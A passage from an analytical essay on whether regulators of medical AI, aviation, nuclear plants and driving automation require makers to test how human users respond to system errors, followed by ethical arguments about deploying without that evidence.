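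The issue will arise more often as makers obtain permission for updates in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on plans in which a maker describes future changes to its AI and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises a plan, the maker can release those changes without a new submission for each one. The software's errors could then change several times between reviews, and whether any users take part in the testing depends on the maker's plan.

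### Draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA comes closer to addressing the problem in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), issued on 7 January 2025. The draft was still not final in October 2026, when the FDA put it among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even a final version would contain recommendations, not legal duties.

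The draft extends testing from the model to the people working with it. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. The FDA also notes that users may be unable to check an AI's recommendations. It expects misinterpretation to be a greater problem when users have little training, decisions are urgent or the model is repeatedly updated. The concern about updates is hard to reconcile with the lesion-detection example, in which an update to the model needs no new human factors data.

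Under the draft, makers may need to address any risk from misuse or misinterpretation, not only the risk of serious harm that makes a task critical. For a complex device, the FDA suggests a small clinical study that records how users interpret the AI's outputs and what they do next. A maker that did this would collect much of the data it needs to calculate an error acceptance rate.

A reader study can provide similar data with almost no extra work. Suppose ten doctors each read 240 scans with the X-ray program, which is wrong on 12 of them. The doctors would see a wrong output 120 times in total, and the makers could count how often they accepted it. But the draft focuses on whether doctors do better with the software overall, so the makers could report a higher average and never look separately at those 120 readings. The 12 errors might also include none of the rare, dangerous kind that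 the makers could test by planting them.

The FDA warns that poorly designed and untested explanations "could also significantly mislead users" and recommends validating explanations through appropriate testing. It does not specify that the tests should include wrong explanations. A manufacturer could therefore show doctors only good heatmaps and find that they understood them, without learning how doctors respond when the highlighted area has no connection with the AI's answer.

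None of these FDA texts requires a maker to show users deliberately wrong outputs or explanations. A maker could include them in a human factors validation test, and a reviewer could ask for them, but the decision depends on the maker's risk analysis and the reviewer's judgement.

The FDA is still deciding how to treat devices that use generative AI, which includes LLMs. No medical device on the market uses it in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about such devices (FDA, 2026). The paper's two scales of risk are how independently the software acts and how much harm would follow from relying on an incorrect output, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals,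 since patients may be less able to judge its reliability.

On the second scale, the FDA would thus rank these devices by how bad the consequences of relying on an incorrect output would be, but not by how often people would rely on one. The proposed evaluation combines benchmark tests of the software with clinical confirmation, which could be as light as a retrospective evaluation. Running a chatbot on old records would show how often it is wrong, but not what a patient would do with its answer. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, exam scores and simulated patients were both poor substitutes for testing with real people.

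### Decision-support software outside the FDA's review

US law excludes some software that advises doctors from the definition of a medical device if it meets certain conditions, so the FDA doesn't review it. One condition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, is that a professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The X-ray program can't qualify for this exclusion, because software that analyses medical images remains a device. A program that reads a patient's written record and recommends a drug might qualify.

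The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. In the 2022 version, it discussed automation bias under the condition that software only support a professional's decision. It reasoned that doctors might automatically follow a single specific answer, especially in an emergency, so software that gave one was likely to be a device. The 2026 version moves automation bias to the condition about independent review. The FDA also no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. More software can therefore reach hospitals without the FDA examining how doctors respond to its errors.

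The change makes some sense. When only one antibiotic is suitable, a developer shouldn't have to make the program list an unsuitable second option to avoid regulation. Doctors also use textbooks and guidelines that the FDA doesn't review, and a program that shows its sources is more like those than like a scanner.

The condition for exempting a program from review is that a doctor could check its reasons. It doesn't require that she does, or that checking helps. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians did check the sources, and when these seemed to support a wrong answer, they often abandoned a right one. The visible reasons that exempt a program from review can therefore also make its errors convincing.

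### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates high-risk systems in many fields, including medicine, employment and policing. It distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, from the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. Four articles are most relevant to how users respond to errors:

| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and test the system before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance |
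| 13, information | Give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and how to interpret its output |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, override it and stop it |
| 15, accuracy | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, declare it in the instructions, and make the system resilient to errors |

Article 9 of the AI Act offers the best legal basis for testing users' responses. It covers risks that arise when people use a system as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. A doctor who accepts the program's result when it has missed a collapsed lung is arguably using it as intended, since its purpose is to inform her decision. If she has stopped looking at the X-rays altogether, that is probably misuse, but it is certainly foreseeable given decades of research on automation. The provider has to consider the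 risk in either case. It could then set a threshold, such as doctors accepting no more than 30% of the program's missed collapsed lungs, and test against it. But Article 9 does not specify that measure, so a provider could set thresholds only for the program's accuracy.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, not the accuracy of the people using it. Article 13 is more useful to a hospital because it requires the instructions to describe known circumstances in which using the system may create risks. A provider that has never tested how doctors respond to errors will have fewer such circumstances to report. The instructions may also have to cover features that help explain the system's output.

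Article 14 also mentions automation bias, but it requires only that providers enable overseers to remain aware of it. The results for AI-trained doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues suggest that being aware of the bias does not ensure that people resist it.

The wording of Article 14 leaves open whether a provider must test human oversight. A provider might try to comply with a training video, an on-screen warning and an override button. A strict regulator could reply that people must be able to oversee the system *effectively*, which only a test can establish. Technical standards may settle the question by specifying what providers have to demonstrate. At present, none of the four articles expressly requires a provider to show users wrong outputs or wrong explanations.

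These duties will apply to most high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the 2026 amendments postponed them. Medical devices fall under the later date if EU law requires an independent body to assess them. In most cases, a system on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. An X-ray program that a hospital buys in 2027 could therefore remain outside these four articles for years.

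### Whether oversight should have to be shown to work

Ben Green argued for a stricter rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms public bodies use for decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. He argued that research had shown people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them.

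He argues that an oversight requirement that doesn't work is worse than none, because it reassures the public and so makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm. When something goes wrong, the blame then falls on the employee who was supposed to catch the error rather than on the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

Green therefore wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Applied to the X-ray program, this would mean a hospital couldn't count the emergency doctor as a safeguard until somebody had shown how many missed collapses doctors catch.

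The trials with clinicians support part of Green's argument, but the results vary too much to support the view that people generally can't oversee AI. Physicians in the skin study led by Xu kept their accuracy when the AI was wrong, and people in the maze experiments caught errors once an explanation made checking easy. This variation weakens Green's pessimism but strengthens his demand for evidence. Because oversight works in some cases and fails in others, it has to be tested, and a general rule requiring it isn't enough.

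One objection is that the rule holds algorithms to a standard that existing practice doesn't meet. Hospitals have never had to prove that a second doctor catches the first one's mistakes. If doctors working alone miss 20 collapsed lungs a year, and would miss 12 with the program, then each year spent waiting for proof of good oversight means eight more missed diagnoses. Green's rule can meet this objection if evidence about overall results counts. A trial like the Swedish one in breast screening shows that the whole arrangement works, including whatever oversight the radiologists provide. But until someone runs such a trial, the hospital doesn't know whether doctors using the program would miss 12 collapsed lungs a year or 30.

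Another reply is that a test before adoption proves less than it seems to, because people probably accept more errors in daily use than in a test. An agency could meet Green's requirement with a short laboratory study and then be falsely reassured in the way he criticised. This is a reason to treat the evidence as provisional and keep checking, but it doesn't justify requiring no evidence.

Human oversight can also serve purposes other than catching errors. A patient may want a person who can listen to an objection, explain a decision and take responsibility for it. A doctor can also stop using a program that is obviously broken, even if she misses its subtler mistakes. These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they don't justify assuming that she will notice when the program misses a collapsed lung. The hospital could require her signature for accountability and still calculate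 the program's risk as if she accepted every error, until a test showed otherwise.

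## What aviation, nuclear and road safety rules require

The question of whether a person can catch a machine's mistakes is older than AI, and regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and cars have dealt with it for decades. They differ in how much proof they want and whether they want it before or after people start using the machine.

### An assumption about pilots

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines plane of the same model crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, killing 157. On both flights, false readings from a sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function that pushed the nose down.

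MCAS followed a fixed rule and was not AI. The rule applied when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted. If either of two sensors measured too steep an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if they did so and the sensor still measured a steep angle, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later.

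The case is still relevant to the claim about AI, because a crew has to deal with a machine's wrong action whether a fixed rule or a trained model produced it. Boeing had also predicted how pilots would respond, as the makers of any AI system with a human backup must. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that prediction in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019. The NTSB reported that Boeing classified an erroneous activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This classification determines how strict the requirements are for the equipment, procedures and training.

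Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing based its classification on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and immediately counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, they would carry out a memorised procedure that includes flipping two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric controls.

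Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the extra force on the control column and notice the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the sensor's false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit.

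This was a form of error injection, but Boeing injected only the wrong action and left out the other effects of the fault behind it. The makers of the hypothetical sepsis alert could make the same mistake. A loose sensor on a patient that triggers a false alert may also set off the bedside monitor, and a nurse who handles the alert well in a quiet test might handle it badly with the monitor sounding.

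Crews responded to the fault in different ways. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft. The captain used the cutout switches, turned the electric controls back on, saw the problem return and cut them off again. The crew then adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight and landed. On the next flight, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time with the switches on the control wheel, but did not fully counter the last few movements. The Ethiopian crew apparently did use the cutout switches, but the nose still tended to drop and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that the electric controls were on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then lowered the nose once more.

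The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and did not judge the pilots' actions. Its findings show that the assumption was wrong, but not how much it contributed to each crash.

A function that can repeatedly push the nose down because of a single bad sensor needs a better design, and Boeing later wrote a software update with additional layers of protection. The original design passed partly because Boeing expected crews to deal with the failure in time, so the design had to meet only the requirements for a "major" hazard. If a realistic test had shown that some crews didn't, the hazard might have gone into a higher class with stricter design requirements.

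### Aircraft certification since the crashes

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said manufacturers that assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly to a failure should consider every alert and indication that could accompany it. It also said the FAA should develop methods for checking such assumptions, then build them into its regulations and guidance. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make mistakes with a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but manufacturers did not commonly use them and the FAA did not require them.

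Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directs the FAA to make manufacturers consider realistic pilot response times when they assess the safety of significant changes to an existing airliner. That is stricter than assuming an immediate response. But a manufacturer could perhaps take a realistic response time from earlier research without showing pilots the new failure.

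The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation to match the EU AI Act's requirements. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, and include guidance on human factors. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

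In a 2026 paper published by the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". EASA wants people to have a workable role, with training, alerts and the means to override the system and recover from its failures. EASA's slides on the proposal move over-reliance into the part on human factors. The move could matter in practice because human factors specialists are used to testing how people behave.

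Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA also intends to classify AI systems by how much authority they have, and by their impact on safety. Authority alone would be a poor guide to the danger, because a program that has little authority and only gives advice can still cause errors. The doctors in Pakistan did much worse when an optional chatbot gave them bad advice.

EASA goes further on explanations than the FDA or the AI Act. The second issue of its concept paper on AI, from 2024, includes an objective that applicants ensure their systems' explanations are valid. The 2026 paper adds that the level of explanation should suit the safety context. Suppose fuel is running low and an AI assistant correctly advises a pilot to divert, but gives a thunderstorm as the reason. The pilot sees no storm on the radar and flies on. A validity check before release could find the false explanation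 so the maker could correct it. If some false explanations remained, only a test with pilots would show how many pilots would reject the good advice.

EASA has since proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which extends to operations where the human user is remote or absent.

### Failing automation in a nuclear control room

The *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2012 guide to reviewing plant designs, gives staff a detailed procedure for finding out whether operators can cope when automation fails. In integrated system validation, crews work through realistic scenarios in a simulator to test whether the equipment, software, procedures and people can together run the plant safely.

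The scenarios should include failures of sensors, automatic controls, alarms and displays. One of the guide's examples of a difficult situation is a ruptured steam generator tube when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal the leak have also failed. The remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. Other scenarios should provoke human errors to see whether the crew can recover. The company applying for approval should not favour textbook accidents or scenarios that it expects to go well.

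The NRC also wants the simulator to reproduce the noise, lighting and delays of the real control room. Such a simulator would show a false sensor reading together with its other effects, which Boeing's test left out.

Participants should be licensed operators who vary in age and experience. They should not include the company's own designers, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews picked for their skill. The company should train participants as it would train the plant's staff, but not on the test scenarios. The people running the validation must have had no part in the design.

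The company decides in advance how it will measure performance and which measures the design must pass. For example, it might require crews to start emergency cooling within ten minutes of a leak. Measures of workload and of how well operators understand the plant's condition can help explain a failure. If the design fails a required measure, the company should resolve the problem before the design is accepted. It can send the NRC its detailed plan first and the results later. The *Human Factors Engineering Verification and Validation Implementation Plan* (2024) from NuScale, a developer of small reactors, is one such plan.

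The guide also covers changes to a plant after approval. Validation should address any effects of these changes on operators' performance, even if the displays and controls stay the same, although minor changes may not need validation. In the FDA's lesion-detector example, by contrast, an improved algorithm needed no new human factors data because the interface was unchanged.

Even this test can't establish that failures will be rare. If six crews all handle a scenario correctly, the upper 95% confidence bound on the share of crews that would fail is still 39%. The crews also don't have to weigh safety against the cost of shutting down a real plant. The NRC mentions this as a possible limitation and advises companies to allow a margin in case performance varies more in practice than in the test.

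NUREG-0711 is guidance, so a company can propose another method. A binding rule for new reactors that the NRC completed in 2026 is much less specific. The eCFR text, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, requires plant designs to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors engineering principles". Where safety depends on operators' actions, human factors analyses must support the staffing plan. The rule itself does not mention simulator validation.

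The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) lets its staff adjust the depth of a review to the reactor. The staff wrote NUREG-0711 for large water-cooled reactors, but some new designs may shut down safely through natural physical processes, without human action. A full set of simulator trials for such a plant could cost a lot and reveal little. Morrow and Hughes Green, who work on human factors at the NRC, warn of a harder case in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* (2026), in which a highly autonomous plant still relies on operators to step in when something unforeseen happens. They describe integrated system validation as a way for companies to demonstrate that operators can perform in normal and abnormal conditions.

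### Drivers who stop watching

Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's speed and steering, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no regulator had to approve Autopilot before people used it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible defects afterwards.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially thought to be in use. Many turned out to be unrelated, unclear or another driver's fault. In 211 of the 956 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

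For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 140 metres in five seconds, so in more than half of these crashes an attentive driver would have had a good chance to brake. But in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Bainbridge described this difficulty in people who monitor automation that rarely fails.

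The drivers had passed Tesla's own engagement checks, but those checks didn't reliably distinguish drivers who would respond to a hazard from drivers who wouldn't. NHTSA concluded that the checks and Autopilot's warnings did not adequately keep drivers' attention on the road.

These figures come only from crashes, so they don't measure how often drivers caught Autopilot's mistakes. We can't tell from them whether driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

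NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while the other systems tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead them to expect too much. In another 55 crashes from the detailed part of the analysis, drivers seem to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it, while the car kept controlling its speed. Most of those cars crashed within five seconds.

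In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot to add stronger controls through a software update, nearly six years after the first crashes that NHTSA analyzed. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* attributes the crashes partly to "foreseeable misuse". Quartz reported that when NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the update worked, because some updated cars had also crashed.

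### Rules for assisted and automated driving

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, gives carmakers a process for finding dangers before release that arise even when nothing in the car has broken. These dangers arise either because the system can't handle a situation or because people misuse it in ways the maker could have expected. For example, a driver who reads messages while the car steers won't be ready to brake if the system overlooks a stopped truck. Under the standard, makers analyse such cases, change the design and check that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

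UN Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance, came into force in 2024 and applies in countries that have adopted it. Early principles for the regulation, set out in a presentation by Bocharov (2021), keep the driver responsible for the car and require the system to prevent foreseeable misuse and be able to assess whether the driver is continuously involved. The Autopilot crashes are a reason to test how well that assessment works, since drivers can pass a check and still not brake.

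In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One version is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other is for countries, such as the United States, that let makers certify their own. The first version was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

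Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must submit a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe, with evidence for each claim. An authority or a designated assessor reviews it. The car must also guard against foreseeable misuse, for example by disabling the manual controls while it drives itself. Disabling them would prevent the needless takeovers that Kaufman and colleagues feared, but it would also prevent a passenger from taking over when the car makes a mistake.

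The rules contain few fixed thresholds. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft for self-certifying countries requires that a car's driving not cause a collision but sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The drafts rely mainly on the maker's safety management, its safety case, and reports once the cars are in use, as their Japanese co-chair explained at a meeting recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

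Whether a maker has to test users' responses therefore depends largely on the claims in its safety case and the evidence the assessor will accept. If the maker claims that a person will take the wheel within ten seconds of a request, the assessor could demand a trial with ordinary drivers, including some who are watching a film when the request comes. An amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows that the regulation also covers whether the user is looking at the parts of the scene that matter for driving. A camera can check where the user is looking, but not whether they have noticed a hazard there.

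The UN rules address some errors in the information a car gives its occupants. Under the draft that Sidley quotes, the car must immediately indicate whether an attempt to activate an automated feature has succeeded. A false signal that the car had taken over would break this rule. Confusion about who is steering can be dangerous, as it was for the drivers who unknowingly switched off Autopilot's steering. But the rule covers only whether a feature is on, and neither ISO 21448 nor the UN rules appear to specifically require a car to give correct reasons for its driving decisions, such as braking. The wrong explanations in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues would come under these rules only if the maker or the assessor treated them as a hazard.

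In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and plans to accept comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Who has to test, and who may assume

The three fields treat the person's response to failure differently:

| Field | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear control rooms (US) | Guidance calls for crews to face failures in a simulator | Later changes that affect operators' tasks may need new validation |
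| Airliners (US) | Manufacturers may assume how trained pilots respond, within limits | Accident investigations can expose wrong assumptions |
| Driver assistance (US) | Makers certify their own cars | NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| Automated driving (UN rules) | An authority or assessor reviews the safety case | Makers report on cars in use |

A severe nuclear accident can affect a whole region, which may explain why the NRC wants the most evidence in advance. A single car crash kills far fewer people, but the Tesla recall covered more than two million cars, and drivers in all of them could make the same mistake. An untested assumption can therefore cause more harm than the severity of one accident suggests.

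The assumption that users will respond correctly is also weakest for cars. Nuclear operators and airline pilots are licensed for their jobs and practise emergencies in simulators, while most drivers get no training in supervising a machine. Testing drivers would be easier in some ways, since a driving simulator costs far less than a replica control room and ordinary drivers are easy to recruit. But a carmaker would need many more participants, because a plant has only a few crews, while a car may have drivers of any age on any road.

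Nuclear validation also comes closest to testing how people respond to false information from a machine. NUREG-0711 describes a faulty sensor that makes a display falsely indicate a disturbance in the plant. A crew that believes the display might shut down equipment that is working properly, much as a passenger might grab the wheel after hearing a false announcement. But the false information in that example is about the state of the plant, so a company could pass the test without showing operators an automatic system that did the right thing and gave the wrong reason for it.

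## Whether deploying without this knowledge is wrong

A company can follow every rule that applies to it and still release a system without knowing how users respond to its errors. The fifth premise of the argument is that this is unsafe or wrong if the company could have found out. The three main arguments for this premise are based on harm, consent and responsibility, and some support a stricter requirement than others. The main argument against it is that delaying deployment leads to deaths.

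### Harm that a test could have prevented

The argument from harm has three premises:

1. If users respond badly to the system's errors, people may die or suffer serious injury.
2. The makers could find out how users respond at a cost that is small compared with that harm.
3. It is wrong to expose people to a serious hazard that one could have measured at such a cost.

Under this argument, whether the decision to deploy is wrong depends on what the makers could have known, not on how things turn out. Similarly, a driver who runs a red light at an empty junction acts wrongly even though nobody is hurt.

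Tests before release can reveal serious hazards without endangering the public. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system, in simulation and on a closed track. It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver, and some of its failures occurred in situations nobody had known were unsafe for it. They tested the software's driving and not its users, but testing doctors on invented cases is at least as harmless.

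Most disagreements will be about the second premise. Testing is a small burden compared with a death from a missed collapsed lung, but it may be a greater burden than any harm from a program that sorts routine follow-up images. The argument therefore supports a requirement proportionate to the possible harm rather than a ban. It also leaves makers free to measure the hazard in another way, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did by counting cancers.

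### An experiment without consent

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when there is too little experience of its use to judge its benefits and risks. Releasing such a technology is an experiment on society. Medical researchers normally need people's consent before experimenting on them, so if releasing the X-ray program is an experiment on patients and nobody has asked for their consent, the release seems wrong.

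Taken strictly, this argument requires more than Kaufman and colleagues asked for. Even if the makers knew exactly how often doctors accept a missed collapse, the patients would still not have agreed to the risk.

Van de Poel rejects the strict requirement that everyone a new technology puts at risk must consent to it. A city can't identify everyone who will cross the road in front of a robotaxi. Even if it could, asking for each person's consent would give each of them a veto, however much others stood to gain. Consent also has to be informed, and with a new technology the information may not exist. User testing would supply some of it. For example, somebody has to run a test before a hospital can tell patients that doctors caught 12 of the 20 collapses the AI missed.

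In place of individual consent, van de Poel proposes 16 conditions derived from four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. One is that there is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits, so laboratory and field tests have to come first. Others include monitoring the technology, being able and willing to stop, expanding gradually, informing people, letting them withdraw, getting approval from a democratically legitimate body, and compensating people for harm that can't be reversed. He doesn't intend the conditions as a checklist, and stronger moral reasons can override any of them.

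Some of these conditions are hard to meet in an emergency or on a public road. A patient struggling to breathe can't really withdraw from the X-ray program, and a pedestrian can avoid robotaxis only by staying at home. When people can't protect themselves by refusing, it matters more that the makers have tested the system.

Van de Poel's version supports requiring proportionate testing before release, because makers need only use reasonable means to gain knowledge. It also supports monitoring after release for anything the tests couldn't reveal. A company that neither tests nor monitors exposes people to the risks of an experiment without learning from it.

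### Blame for the person who was supposed to notice

The remaining argument concerns users. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame an operator who had little control over what an automated system did. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the machine's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automation handed control to the pilots, who raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. American news reports focused on the pilots' failure. Elish points out that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. The certification rules also treated an autopilot as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time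 to take over, and no certificate covered how well the pilots and the automation worked together.

Another case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise her, and the vehicle's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver may have been watching a video, so she may well have deserved some of the blame. But Uber had given her the job of monitoring an automated system, which people are known to do badly.

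Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of investigation and the technicians had no way to see the fault.

The ethical argument runs as follows:

1. If a system relies on a person to catch its errors, others will tend to blame that person for the errors they miss.
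2. It is unfair to blame people for missing errors that nobody has shown they could catch.
3. A company shouldn't put people in a position where it can foresee that others will blame them unfairly.

Doctors probably cannot always catch the errors. Hudes reports in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that only two of the 225 physicians in the 2026 preprint on deliberately harmful advice noticed that someone had manipulated the advice.

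Experiments show that blame can depend greatly on how a hospital organises the work. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 282 people to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit. In the case, an AI had correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that is dangerous for someone with a brain bleed, and suffered permanent brain damage.

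Among participants who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, nearly 75% sided with the patient. Among those who read that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it, 53% did. The AI's output, the radiologist's conclusion and the injury were the same in both versions. Jurors may reasonably have seen looking twice as a sign of care, but the radiologist is the one on trial even though a hospital often decides the workflow.

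The AI was right in this case, so the study doesn't show how jurors treat a doctor who accepts an AI's mistake. AJMC (2026), a health-care publication, notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would also reduce liability when the AI misses the problem.

A larger experiment included cases in which the doctor had accepted the AI's advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 2,560 American and German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. American adults, for example, rated accepting it at 5.45 out of 7 and rejecting it at 4.74. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, participants judged the two choices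 about equally reasonable.

A doctor who rejected the standard dose departed from both the AI's advice and normal practice, so the experiment can't fully separate the two. But if doctors expect more blame for overruling an AI than for following it, they have a reason to accept its output when in doubt, including when it is wrong.

Doctors disagree about who should be liable. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. In November 2026, the American Medical Association decided to campaign for laws that protect doctors who decline AI advice and make vendors liable when a defective product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

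Such laws expose a gap in the argument from responsibility. A vendor that accepted all the blame would no longer be treating the doctor unfairly, even if it had tested nothing. Patients would be no safer unless the prospect of lawsuits persuaded the vendor to test. The argument therefore supports a strict but narrow rule: a company may not both rely on a person to catch errors and let that person take the blame until it has shown that people in that role can catch them. The argument alone doesn't support banning the system.

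### What waiting costs

A company can reply that people die while it runs its tests. If the X-ray program would save lives, the patients who die before it is deployed matter as much as those an untested program might harm.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research organisation, estimated the cost of waiting for self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), they compared two policies. One allowed the cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. They examined 500 scenarios, and in none of them did waiting lead to fewer deaths in the long term. In some, it cost more than half a million lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives this example for the United States:

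| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Years until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early-release scenario assumes that the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that whoever uses the model has to specify how quickly the cars spread and improve. They expected cars to improve faster if more were on the road, and thought rapid improvement was implausible without widespread deployment.

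Waymo's record casts some doubt on that. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites company figures showing that its robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The fleet had only about 4,000 cars, and Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes over 50 million miles.

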